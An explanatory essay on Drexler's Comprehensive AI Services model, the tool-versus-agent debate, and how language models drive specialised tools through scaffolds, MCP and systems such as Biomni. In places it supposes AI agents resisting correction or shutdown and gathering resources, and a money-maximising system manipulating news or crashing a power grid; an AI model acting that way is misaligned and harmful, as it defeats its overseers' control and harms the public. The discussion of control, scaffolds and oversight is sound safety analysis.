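# Comprehensive AI services built from tool-using models: can capable systems avoid goal-directed agency?

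## What is the proposal to build AI as services instead of as an agent?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence that the engineer Eric Drexler published in 2019. In this model, general capability belongs to a collection of AI systems rather than to any single one. Each system does a limited job for somebody and then stops, and some systems build others. Drexler offered the model as an alternative to the picture behind much AI risk research, in which one very capable machine, an agent, acts in the world to reach its own goals.

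Many of the most serious worries about AI concern agents of this kind. A machine far more capable than its builders, pursuing a goal they specified badly, might resist correction or gather power because doing so helps with the goal. If people can get what they want from AI (proofs, designs, translations, medical research) without building such a machine, then perhaps nobody has to work out how to give it exactly the right goals. People disagreed about whether this is possible before Drexler's report, in an earlier debate about a simpler proposal.

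### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell, where he was co-executive director, did not recommend donations to the institute, a small organisation that worked on the safety of future AI. The institute expected a machine much more intelligent than people to have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and to act to maximise that number. It therefore wanted to work out a "friendly" function in advance. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected a safer design.

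Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route changes some settings and gets another. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to this behaviour, as one can to any behaviour, but no single quantity determines everything the program does, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick anybody.

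He then described the difference using two programs, each with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given existing data D. A tool AI then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions scored well. An agent AI instead executes A. Because the first step is the same, a programmer who can write the agent can also write the tool, and Karnofsky thought this was true of nearly all existing software. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered aloud on television, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidate answers with their scores. The tool's program contains no instruction to bring about a high value of P, so Karnofsky considered it a category error to say that the program wants something.

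He had already met several replies. Some people told him that very capable AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He answered that people could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and take a better tool out at the end. Others said that a tool must gather data, which is already a way of acting. But the program can treat D as fixed, he said, and display a recommendation to collect more. He did much less to rebut the reply that people would build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. He said only that this would call for security measures against reckless builders, who would hardly stop to apply a theory of friendliness. (The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which traces the tool idea back to an exchange Karnofsky had with Jaan Tallinn in 2011, carries a stronger form of that reply in its title.)

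The weaker part of the proposal seems to me to be the first step, the calculation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had argued, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn and pick one good answer out of a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague. The argument is weak for Google Maps, since programmers wrote the scoring rule and supplied the maps, but stronger for a system that chooses its own lines of inquiry while it calculates. The clean separation between calculating and executing also comes from code that programmers wrote by hand. A network that learned its behaviour from data has no such separation inside it, although the software around it can still be written not to execute its outputs.

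In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) revised part of his view. He had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons to be unconcerned about the goals of advanced AI, and that the tool-agent distinction was a good candidate for such a reason. After getting to know the field better, he no longer believed the experts had such reasons. This change of mind was about the experts and does not refute the distinction itself.

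### Services, and the service of making services

Karnofsky's tool is still one very capable program, but it doesn't act. Drexler proposed to split it into separate services. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from how engineers produce AI systems and what people use them for. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop that January, condenses the argument into a chain of questions. Drexler argues that AI systems come from research and development, and that in time they will be able to perform the tasks people perform now. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI will come to automate that too, and the technology will begin to improve itself.

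Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that performs a task within set bounds on what it produces, what resources it uses and how long it takes. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the system receives text, returns a translation, and is finished. A very good translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology. Drexler imagined one with superhuman knowledge of all three, because the bounds apply to the job rather than to the system's knowledge. A service's client can be a person or another system. For example, a self-driving car contains perception and planning services whose clients are other parts of the car.

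The car also shows that a service can act in the world. In Karnofsky's terms it is an agent AI, because it executes its plan. Drexler accepted this, and counted agents with stable, limited tasks among the products that services can supply. He objected to the idea that general capability requires a single agent with open-ended goals.

Drexler takes general intelligence to be the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. For AI that exists to serve people, each capability is a potential service, so general intelligence amounts to a service that supplies new services. If someone asks for something that no existing system does, one service interprets the request and asks the client to clarify it. Others suggest designs, build a candidate, criticise it and test it. After release, others monitor the product, collect complaints and prepare an upgrade. Each of these jobs is bounded too. Other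 development services build the services that do this work, a regress Drexler called loopy and not infinite. He summarised the idea on his slides as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", where the C stands for "comprehensive" and AGI is artificial general intelligence.

Part of the proposal is true by definition, as Drexler says. If the services are comprehensive, an agent cannot offer anything beyond them, so someone who thinks it can has either misunderstood the model or doubts that people could put it into practice. That doubt remains open because the definition does not establish whether development services can fill every gap, or whether they can do it as cheaply as one big system would.

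### Faster progress without self-modification

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually pictured one system repeatedly rewriting itself. Drexler agreed that an explosion could happen but rejected this picture of it. If AI can eventually automate and speed up any human task, and the unautomated parts of AI research are human tasks, then AI can eventually automate and speed up all of AI research. The first premise already assumes nearly all of the conclusion, but the argument is still interesting because none of its steps involves a system rewriting itself. By 2017 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

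In Drexler's account, a central development service improves an AI system, rather than the system altering itself. The service gathers data from all of the many copies in use and uses large amounts of computation to produce a new version, which testers examine before the operator installs it everywhere. A fleet of N cars, for example, collects a given amount of driving experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car falls in the same proportion, so a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

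Drexler also argued that in stories of runaway AI, a system becomes good at improving AI before it acquires the skills to seize control. Developers would therefore have a powerful research tool before they had a dangerous agent, and they would have ordinary engineering reasons to divide its abilities among separate components that they can test. They would gain nothing by combining the whole process in one opaque system. He also expected that basic research could run fast with little supervision, because better algorithms do not affect the world until somebody builds an application with them. That holds only as long as the research systems cannot act outside the research. The argument as a whole concerns incentives, and it shows that recursive progress does not require a self-modifying agent, but it does not show that nobody will build one.

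The proposal rests on a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, using the same word because the two are so closely linked in humans. Drexler asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve hard problems. People would still call that scientist intelligent. Software engineers routinely separate learning from competence. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses reward signals to adjust a system, and the finished system then does its work without receiving any reward.

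The distinction between learning and competence matters for control. If intelligence had to include learning, any intelligent system would keep changing while people used it, and earlier tests would be poor evidence of its current behaviour. But a system that has stopped learning can be extremely competent and still be the same system that the testers examined. Drexler conceded that developers can combine learning and action in one system, but claimed that they need not and that separating the two often works better.

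### Bounded tasks and instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in conversation around 1990 that a machine whose only aim is to play the best possible chess could serve that aim by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually do better if it continues to exist, keeps its goals unchanged, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. An agent might therefore resist being switched off even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

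Drexler replied with another of Bostrom's theses, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence places almost no restriction on what its final goal can be. If so, a superhuman intelligence can have the goal of translating a single sentence. Bostrom's argument covers a wide range of goals, but Drexler pointed out that it covers only goals that concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Acquiring resources or protecting its own existence would not improve the translation, and would waste time and computation.

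Drexler concluded from this that stronger optimisation can make a system safer, contrary to much of the earlier writing. He wrote that optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Fitting a machine closely to one job removes whatever the job does not need, which is why a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if the developers of an AI system reward the result and penalise side effects and the use of computing resources, pressure towards efficiency should remove the planning and modelling that an instrumental goal would require.

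This argument depends on two conditions. The objective must be limited in time, space and scope, and somebody must penalize the use of computation and side effects. Drexler thought that practical tasks nearly always meet the first condition or could easily be made to. He found that each task in a development service, such as consulting users, configuring systems or monitoring quality, was bounded. He did not deny that the collection of services as a whole would show tendencies like those on Bostrom's list. Firms and software already tend to persist and gain resources if they are useful, and he called such tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light. Whether a set of services with tropisms could amount to an agent is a separate question, and Drexler's answer was that it has no more of a will than an economy does.

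### Forecast, recommendation and admitted risks

The slides describe the framework as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". As a forecast, CAIS extends the pattern Drexler saw in the late 2010s, when separate systems handled translation, face recognition and steering, and more and more automated tools helped people build such systems. He expected this progress to continue steadily to a superhuman level, so that the world would already have very capable services by the time anyone could build a superhuman agent. He also recommended that developers keep to this pattern deliberately, with separate components, independent critics and a firm division between the systems that do the development and the systems they deliver. He considered it fortunate that the recommendation matches the forecast, since people adopt safety measures more readily when these don't slow them down.

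The agreement is only partial. Drexler argued that self-modifying general agents offer "no compelling value", but in the same chapter he judged that people would probably build them unless someone actively prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so. Comprehensive services would also make these agents easier to build, and he wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. If the forecast came true without intervention, there would be little need for the recommendation.

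Drexler acknowledged many other risks. Services would help people who mean harm. They would disrupt employment, privacy and military security even where nobody meant harm, and they would supply products that people like but that damage them. Services joined together might unintentionally start to behave like an agent, and he asked for research on the conditions under which that happens. In another of his examples, somebody deliberately gives a system trained by reinforcement learning full access to the internet and tells it to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall. A client might well request such a task, and it has no natural bound. Drexler singled out these money-maximisers as a particularly difficult problem. He judged the most extreme dangers to be relatively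 avoidable, but thought that they and the more conventional ones could arrive sooner than people expected.

### What language models changed

A month after the report appeared, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, a language model (a network that learns by predicting text). Its successors contradicted Drexler's assumption that specialised systems would supply specialised services. He had questioned whether training a single undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would offer a compelling advantage, and thought it implausible that one such system would be the best source of both witty conversation and skilful driving. He had written that an efficient translation program will never plan a vehicle's path, and that abilities far from a system's task will be reliably absent from it. A large language model uses the same network to translate, write code, give advice on chemistry and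 plan a journey. Pressure towards efficiency did not remove the unneeded abilities as he had expected, because broad training made the model good at each task.

The researcher Matthew Barnett set out the correction in 2023. He had understood the report to describe companies training a new model from scratch for every task, beginning with the cheapest. That makes sense while training is cheap, but it becomes very wasteful once adequate performance takes something like 10^25 arithmetical operations. It is then better to train one foundation model on very broad data and adapt it to each task at small cost. Barnett illustrated this with invented prices. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and automation spreads slowly through the economy as each task becomes worth paying for. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs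 $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten tasks together cost $1.009 trillion, so nearly all other tasks are automated soon after the first.

Only a few firms can afford to train the best foundation models, which might make the technology easier to control. But most AI systems will be built from one of these few models, so a fault in one can turn up in every system built from it. Barnett guessed that these two effects on safety roughly cancel out. He still expected specialisation, because a smaller adapted model is cheaper to run, and he regarded his argument as an update to CAIS rather than a refutation. That seems fair on concentration, since Drexler's report had allowed for both strongly and weakly centralised development, but the report was wrong about how the systems would acquire their abilities.

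Barnett also credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed. He replied that the field could have built modular services that people combine like products in an economy, but it had moved towards three big laboratories with three big models. He argued that the copies of ChatGPT are identical, with the same memories and largely the same values apart from what a prompt adds, and that an upgrade reaches all of them at once. He found it hard to see what would divide them into factions. Barnett answered that the copies of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, did not plot or coordinate with one another to pursue long-term goals, and that each was the kind of bounded service Drexler had described. Kokotajlo thought this reflected how OpenAI had chosen to sell the model more than what the model was,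 and that the trend was towards agents.

They used "unified" in different senses, and in 2023 each was right in his own sense, because the copies were alike but did not act together. This similarity already weakens Drexler's proposal somewhat, whatever one thinks about the trend. Much of the safety he promised comes from diverse systems that compete with and check one another, and a critic that shares its weights with the system it criticises is likely to share its blind spots.

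Drexler reviewed the report that same year. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had developed in a way he had not anticipated. A prompt or some further training could adapt a single general model to many narrow roles, so he concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. Language models also strengthened some of his arguments. They acquire most of their knowledge without acting in any environment, which further separates learning from acting, and they can predict what people would approve of, a service he had hoped for in the report.

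Drexler thought some of his other arguments had weakened. He had argued that a general agent would be much more complex to build than a set of services. In his view, language models undercut that claim significantly, though not decisively, because they showed that one system can have very broad abilities. He now thought general agents were more directly accessible than he had believed, and likely to be developed. His argument about bounded goals had also taken what he called a strange twist. A language model need not have goals of its own, but it can play a character who does, and a prompt can make it propose plans for conquering the world. He found this far from reassuring. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused parts, and he expected the main threat to come from people who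 misuse AI or handle it carelessly.

In June 2025, Drexler wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist "becomes a specialized role". The 2023 reassessment had already outlined such a role, in which the most versatile services would interpret what people want and coordinate the work of other models. In time, these services would do much of what an aligned general agent would do, while people kept better ways to direct, monitor and upgrade the parts.

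## How does a language model act as the interface to specialised systems?

A language model only produces text, so it cannot search a database, run a simulation or send an email by itself. For it to serve as the generalist among Drexler's services, developers surround it with ordinary software, called the scaffold, which finds the requests (tool calls) in the model's text, carries them out and returns the results. The model, the scaffold, the specialised systems and any people involved form a composed system.

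### A tool call from start to finish

Suppose a chemist has made a new compound with a molar mass of 300 grams per mole, and wants to know whether 50 milligrams of it will dissolve in 200 millilitres of water. A developer has connected a language model to a search engine for the chemical literature, a program that predicts solubility from a molecule's structure, and a calculator. (The example is imaginary, and so are its numbers.)

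The developer first describes each tool with a name, a few sentences in plain English about what it does, and a schema that lists the arguments it accepts, their types, and which are required. The predictor's schema might require a line of text encoding the molecule's structure and accept an optional temperature. The scaffold puts these descriptions into the model's input next to the chemist's question. The model never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the schema and the result the tool returns, according to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

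The model then generates text, but it can write a request in a fixed format instead of an answer. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the fields of a request: an identifier, the name of the tool, and an object that contains the arguments. The model stops after writing the request. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The scaffold reads the request, runs the predictor with those arguments, and labels the output with the same identifier. It then sends the model a new input containing the original question, the request and the result, and the model generates the next piece of text from this input. The scaffold has to send the conversation again each time because the model carries nothing over between steps by itself.

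The chemist's question might take three calls.

| Step | What the model writes | What the scaffold returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_literature("solubility in water", structure) | No measurement for this compound; a close relative dissolves poorly |
| 2 | predict_solubility(structure, 25 °C) | log S = −3.7, typical error 0.5 |
| 3 | calculate(10^(−3.7) × 300 × 0.2 × 1000) | 11.97 |
| 4 | An answer in English, with no request in it | Nothing; the scaffold shows the answer to the chemist |

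Log S is the base-10 logarithm of the solubility in moles per litre. Multiplying the solubility by the molar mass and the volume gives grams, and the factor of 1,000 converts them to milligrams. So about 12 milligrams will dissolve. An error of 0.5 in log S would change the solubility by a factor of about three, so at most 38 milligrams would dissolve, and the model can tell the chemist with some confidence that 50 milligrams is too much.

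The language model in this trace interpreted the question, which none of the tools could do. It also translated between the predictor, which has no information about beakers, and the calculator, which has none about chemistry. That included recalling what log S means and converting millilitres to litres. The trace is most fragile at this translation step. If the model had written 200 instead of 0.2, the calculator would have done the arithmetic correctly on the wrong number.

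Scaffolds catch some of these mistakes. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a design in which a proposed action runs only if it passes checks against the tool's schema and the operator's policies. Riskier actions get more scrutiny, so a read-only query may go straight through while a payment waits for a person to confirm it. A schema check would reject a request with a missing structure or with a word where a number belongs, but it would accept the 200 because it is a valid number.

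### The same question under three kinds of control

In the trace, the model set the order of the steps, but a developer can also set it in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code directs the models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process.

If the chemist's system is a workflow, its code follows the same procedure every time. It searches the literature, runs the predictor if the search finds no measurement, and puts the prediction into a formula that the developer wrote. The model extracts the structure and the quantities from the question at the start and words the answer at the end. If the system is a router, the model reads the question, chooses one tool, in this case the predictor, and fills in the arguments. The scaffold runs that tool once, so the chemist receives a log S of −3.7 and has to do the conversion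 or send another request. An agent loop produces the trace above, because the model sees each result before it writes the next request.

| | Fixed workflow | Router | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | In the code, which serves one kind of question; the chemist supplies the details | With the chemist; the model gets one request at a time | In the chemist's question, which the scaffold includes in every input |
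| Plan | In the code | With the chemist, who decides what to ask next | In the model's output, open to revision after each result |
| Memory | In the program's variables | In the chemist's notes | In the transcript, which the scaffold stores and resends |
| Stopping rule | The end of the code | One call | An answer without a request, or a limit set in the scaffold |

The three systems respond differently when something unexpected happens. Suppose a search finds a paper reporting that the close relative decomposes in water within minutes. The router misses the paper because it never runs the search. The workflow has no branch for this result, so it still reports 12 milligrams. In the agent loop, the model can look for evidence that the new compound decomposes too, or ask whether the chemist could use another solvent. It can also research decomposition chemistry that nobody asked about, at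 the chemist's expense.

Anthropic describes a maximum number of iterations in the scaffold as a common way to keep control of an agent. For some tools, such as web search, the company runs the loop on its own servers, and a single request can lead to several searches before the developer's application receives anything. That loop also has a cap. When the model reaches it, the response comes back marked as paused, and the application can resend it to let the work continue. If the developer's code does this automatically, the cap does little to limit the work.

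A finer scale appears in Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The four researchers, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, sort systems into five levels according to what the model's output determines:

1. In a simple processor, the output has no effect on what the program does next. The program just prints it.
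2. In a router, the output selects one of several branches that a person wrote.
3. In a tool call, the output selects a function and supplies its arguments.
4. In a multi-step agent, the output also determines whether the program continues. People decide only which functions exist.
5. In a fully autonomous agent, the model writes new code and the system runs it.

The chemist's workflow is near the bottom of this scheme because the model affects the values in the program but not which steps it runs. The chemist's router is at the third level because the model both picks the tool and fills in its arguments, and the agent loop is at the fourth. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each transfer of control, and that developers should not build systems at the fifth level.

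The scale helps show who decides what, but it is a poor measure of danger by itself. If the chemist's calculator accepts Python code, as many do, the whole system moves to the fifth level, even though it can still only do arithmetic. The paper's text is narrower than its table on this point, reserving "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints. By contrast, a third-level system connected to a bank account can lose the chemist's savings in one call. The levels measure how much the model decides, but not what the tools can reach or how long the system runs, which matter at least as much.

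### From routers to loops

Researchers built these forms of control within about a year of each other. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company AI21 Labs, proposed the router. Language models of the time gave nonsensical answers to four-digit additions and did not know the date. The proposed system sends each question to whichever "expert" module suits it, such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database or a smaller language model, and uses the large model if none does. Developers train the experts separately, so adding one does not make the others worse and requires retraining only the router. This structure is very close to the one Drexler had imagined three years earlier, except that it has a general language model as a fallback.

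Most of the paper's experiments test how well the language model passes arithmetic problems to a calculator. The model only had to extract the numbers and the operation from a question, so any wrong answer came from an error in that step. After training on single-digit sums alone, the system added numbers of up to nine digits without a mistake. Without a calculator, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, 26% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. But when Karpas and colleagues trained the system on numerals and tested it on numbers spelled out in words, accuracy fell to 16%. Current models can handle spelled-out numbers, but the result shows that even a reliable tool gives wrong answers when the language model passes it the wrong input.

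*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop its familiar form. An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions A. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language, so writing down a thought also counts as an action. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no result, but it stays in the transcript and influences later steps. For questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, the model had three external actions: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. The model, Google's PaLM, followed the pattern of six worked examples in its prompt without being trained for the task.

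Because "finish" was an action, the model decided when to stop. The researchers limited it to seven steps for these questions and five for a fact-checking task, after which the system switched to another method. They had reason to set a limit, since the model sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They counted this pattern, which was peculiar to ReAct, as a reasoning error, and such errors made up 47% of a sample of failures they labelled by hand. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. None came from invented facts, which accounted for 56% of the failures when the same model reasoned without any tools.

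It is less clear that the thoughts are why ReAct works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts for a text-based game set in a household. GPT models did better when the example reasoning was not interleaved with the actions, and weaker or even irrelevant guidance left their performance unchanged or improved it. These findings undercut ReAct's explanation of why the method works, but they do not challenge the use of each action's results to inform the next, which developers have kept.

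ReAct relied on prompts. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to use tools, and they had to find a way of telling good calls from useless ones without paying people to label them. They had a fairly small model insert possible calls into ordinary web text, ran every call, and checked whether the result made the words that followed easier to predict. Write L for the model's prediction error over the next few words, weighted so that only the first five units of text count. L⁺ is the error when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the error when it sees no call, or sees the call without a result, whichever is lower. The researchers kept a call only if

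L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that they set for each tool. Take the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." A calculator call that returns 0.29 just before the percentage makes "29%" much easier to predict, so it survives. The researchers then trained the model further on the text with the surviving calls in it. When the finished model wrote the symbol that announces a result, the software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let it go on. They allowed at most one call per input, because otherwise the model might keep calling tools and never produce any output.

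Toolformer learned to call tools such as a calculator only where they helped it predict the next words in text a person had written, and it received no reward for completing tasks.

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song et al., 2023), which appeared a few weeks later, looks most like a small version of Drexler's services. It uses ChatGPT to manage the specialised models on Hugging Face's site. Each model comes with a description in English, so ChatGPT can pick one by reading, which makes language what the paper calls a "generic interface". ChatGPT first breaks the user's request into a list of tasks and marks which depend on which. For instance, to draw a girl reading a book in the pose of an existing picture, it lists pose detection as task 0 and image generation as task 1, with a placeholder for the output of task 0. The scaffold narrows the candidates for each task to the most downloaded models of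 the right type, ChatGPT chooses among them, the scaffold runs the chosen models, and ChatGPT writes up the results.

HuggingGPT does not fit neatly into one column of the table above. As in an agent loop, the model writes the plan, but it writes the whole plan before any results come back, and fixed code then carries it out. A person could therefore read the complete plan and veto it before it runs. A ReAct loop has no complete plan to review, because each step depends on the last.

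### Training and a common protocol

By 2025 developers were routinely training their main models to use tools. Lambert's *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, describes the usual sequence. The developer first trains the model to imitate example trajectories, each a full record of requests and results. Other models write most of these, because human-written ones are expensive. The error calculation typically leaves out the tools' outputs, so the model learns to write calls but not to make up their results. A second stage, which compares better trajectories with worse ones, can improve the model's judgement about whether to call a tool. For long tasks, developers then use reinforcement learning. The model works through an entire task with real tools, a grader checks the outcome, and training uses a single reward at the end to make all the actions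 the model took more or less likely in future.

In that last stage, a good call is one that belongs to a successful trajectory, rather than one that helps to predict human text, as in Toolformer. The model can then acquire habits that no person wrote down, including when to check its work, try again or stop.

Training also ties the model to particular scaffolds. Anthropic publishes standard schemas for running shell commands, editing files, keeping notes in a memory directory, and operating a desktop or a browser. It advises developers to use these instead of writing their own, because it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use them. Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably than custom equivalents and recovers better from errors.

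Other systems can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Before MCP, connecting a model to a company's database meant writing a connector for that specific model and database. With MCP, whoever maintains a specialised system sets up a small program, called a server, that lists the system's tools and their schemas in a standard form. Any application that supports the protocol can then discover the tools and call them through the server. The maker of the chemist's solubility predictor would write one server, and every compatible assistant could use it. As Lambert explains, a server can also offer read-only data and ready-made prompts.

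The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits when a new version of the standard came out in July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported fourfold growth within the year and more than 950 servers in Claude's own directory. Downloads overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but a common standard for connecting models to services clearly now exists. Drexler's proposal depends on something like this standard, which his report did not specify.

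The July version also moved some of the memory. In earlier versions, the server could keep track of what had happened in a session without showing it to the model. The new version abolishes sessions, so each request has to be complete in itself. If a server needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. In notes on the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project presented this as an improvement, because the model can reason about such identifiers and pass them from one tool to another. The change also makes the transcript more informative for a human reader, but it makes the model increasingly responsible for keeping track of a long task.

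Other changes strengthen the controls outside the model. A tool about to delete three files can return a request for confirmation instead of a result. The application then asks the user and repeats the call with the answer attached. Servers may do this only while handling a call, so every such prompt relates to a call in progress. Each request also carries the tool's name in its header, so a company's network software can block the request without reading its contents.

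Large numbers of tools create a problem because their descriptions fill up the model's input. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* mentions cases in which tool definitions and results take up more than 50,000 tokens (word fragments) before the model reads the user's request. One remedy is to give the model a tool that searches for other tools. Another, which Anthropic recommends for use with MCP, is to have the model write a program that calls the tools and filters their output, so that only the relevant part reaches the model. This saves a great deal of computation. It also moves an ordinary office assistant to the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, even though the aim was efficiency and nobody set out to build an autonomous agent.

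### When a predictor becomes a controller

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (Sainburg and Weinreb, 2026) describes what happens when developers join a text predictor to a scaffold. A language model learns to predict what people write, and much of that text records people doing things, such as fixing a program, following a laboratory protocol or working through a customer's complaint. A good prediction of the next line in such a record is also a reasonable next action. Once a scaffold executes the prediction and feeds the result back, the text becomes an intervention that changes what the model will see next. The predictor and the scaffold together now steer towards an outcome, which makes them a controller, although the developer may not have changed the model.

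The order is reversed in animals, whose nervous systems evolved to control behaviour and developed prediction because it improved control. The part of the brain that predicts is densely connected to the parts that move muscles and store memories. In a composed system, only a narrow channel of text connects the predictor to the components that act, store memories and decide when to stop. Sainburg and Weinreb call this separation the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division of mind from body, though they use the term to describe software and make no claim about minds.

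The division between the language model and its tools explains why these systems arrived so quickly. Human text contains the results of much trial and error, so a model trained on it starts with a sense of how to break up a task and doesn't have to learn this by experiment. Developers can add a tool without retraining the model. And because the model can act only by sending text to its tools, developers can log, rate-limit, sandbox or refuse any action.

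However, the channel can carry only what its designers thought to put into words. The model may have no way to convey its uncertainty about the solubility figure unless the request includes a field for it. A model that learned from records of other people's actions may wrongly predict the effects of its own, and small errors compound over a long task. The channel is also less transparent than it looks, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be the reasoning that produced its action.

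Behaviour also becomes sensitive to trivial details of the scaffold. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that its model made mistakes with file paths after the agent had moved to another directory. The engineers fixed this without changing the model, by making the tool accept only complete paths. Sainburg and Weinreb see a safety problem in cases like this, and they seem right. If a poorly designed scaffold hides some of a model's abilities, tests run in that scaffold underestimate the model, and someone else's minor repair can later enable abilities that nobody has evaluated.

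The paper places composed systems of this kind between integrated agents and bounded services. Integrated agents learn memory, planning and control together as a single network. They might cope better with a changing environment, but they offer fewer points at which an outsider can inspect or block anything. In bounded services, people keep the authority to act and the AI supplies plans, forecasts and checks. The paper cites Drexler's report as an example of bounded services, which is only partly accurate because Drexler's services included self-driving cars. A system that may only advise is closer to Karnofsky's tool. The paper acknowledges that advice can still shape what people do, and that people who approve recommendations all day may stop reading them.

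The paper offers an argument and a classification, not an experiment, and calling a system a "controller" claims little, since a thermostat is also a controller. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) reserves the term "agency" for systems that have internalised their goals, decision-making and learning. The chemist's agent loop would presumably not qualify, because it gets its goal from a question in its input.

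But Sainburg and Weinreb predict that reinforcement learning will move more and more control from the scaffold into the model unless somebody pushes back. Practice in 2025 and 2026 largely supports this prediction. ReAct's loop was a pattern in a prompt, and models now learn such patterns in training. They also learn which tool to use, how to recover from an error and when to stop. The scaffold may look the same from outside while making fewer of the decisions.

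However much a model has learned, the scaffold still runs every call and can refuse to run it. This control is more useful when each call is small. The scaffold can easily check a request to predict the solubility of one molecule. But if the model submits a two-hundred-line program that calls a dozen tools in an order that depends on their results, the scaffold has to approve or reject the whole program, unless each tool also has its own approval check.

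## How much can a composed system do, and does it beat one general model?

Biomni is a research system for biology and medicine in which one language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. A team led from Stanford University released it in June 2025, and Drexler added it as an example to an essay he was writing about this kind of system. Its developers compared it with a language model working alone and with simpler scaffolds, so their results give some idea of how much its components add.

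### What Biomni can do

In *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose the tools. The model read 2,500 papers, the latest hundred in each of 25 fields, and listed the tasks, software and databases needed to repeat the work. Human experts then verified the tools with test cases. This is a modest version of Drexler's service that makes services, with people still approving each part.

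When a scientist asks a question, Biomni picks the tools that look relevant, writes a plan, and carries it out by writing and running programs, revising the plan as results come in. Some of its parts also contain language models. To search a large online database, the main model sends a question in plain English, and another model turns it into a formal query.

Biomni scored 74.4% on questions that require looking things up in biological databases, about the same as human experts (74.7%) and far above a coding agent that could call functions and run code (40.8%). It scored 81.9% on questions about DNA and protein sequences, against 78.8% for the experts. The developers had used 45 similar questions to refine its connections to the databases, which gave it some advantage over the other systems. They did not prepare it this way for 52 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection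 of very hard academic problems. Biomni got 17.3% right and the coding agent 12.8%, a difference of little more than two questions.

The team also tested Biomni on cloning, the routine but fiddly work of inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier molecule. Biomni wrote protocols for ten tasks, as did a language model on its own, a trainee, and a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years' experience. Reviewers who did not know who had written each protocol judged Biomni's to be as accurate and complete as the postdoc's. They found the trainee's often incomplete. A scientist then followed one of Biomni's protocols in the laboratory. Colonies grew by the next day, and the two that the scientist sequenced contained exactly the intended DNA.

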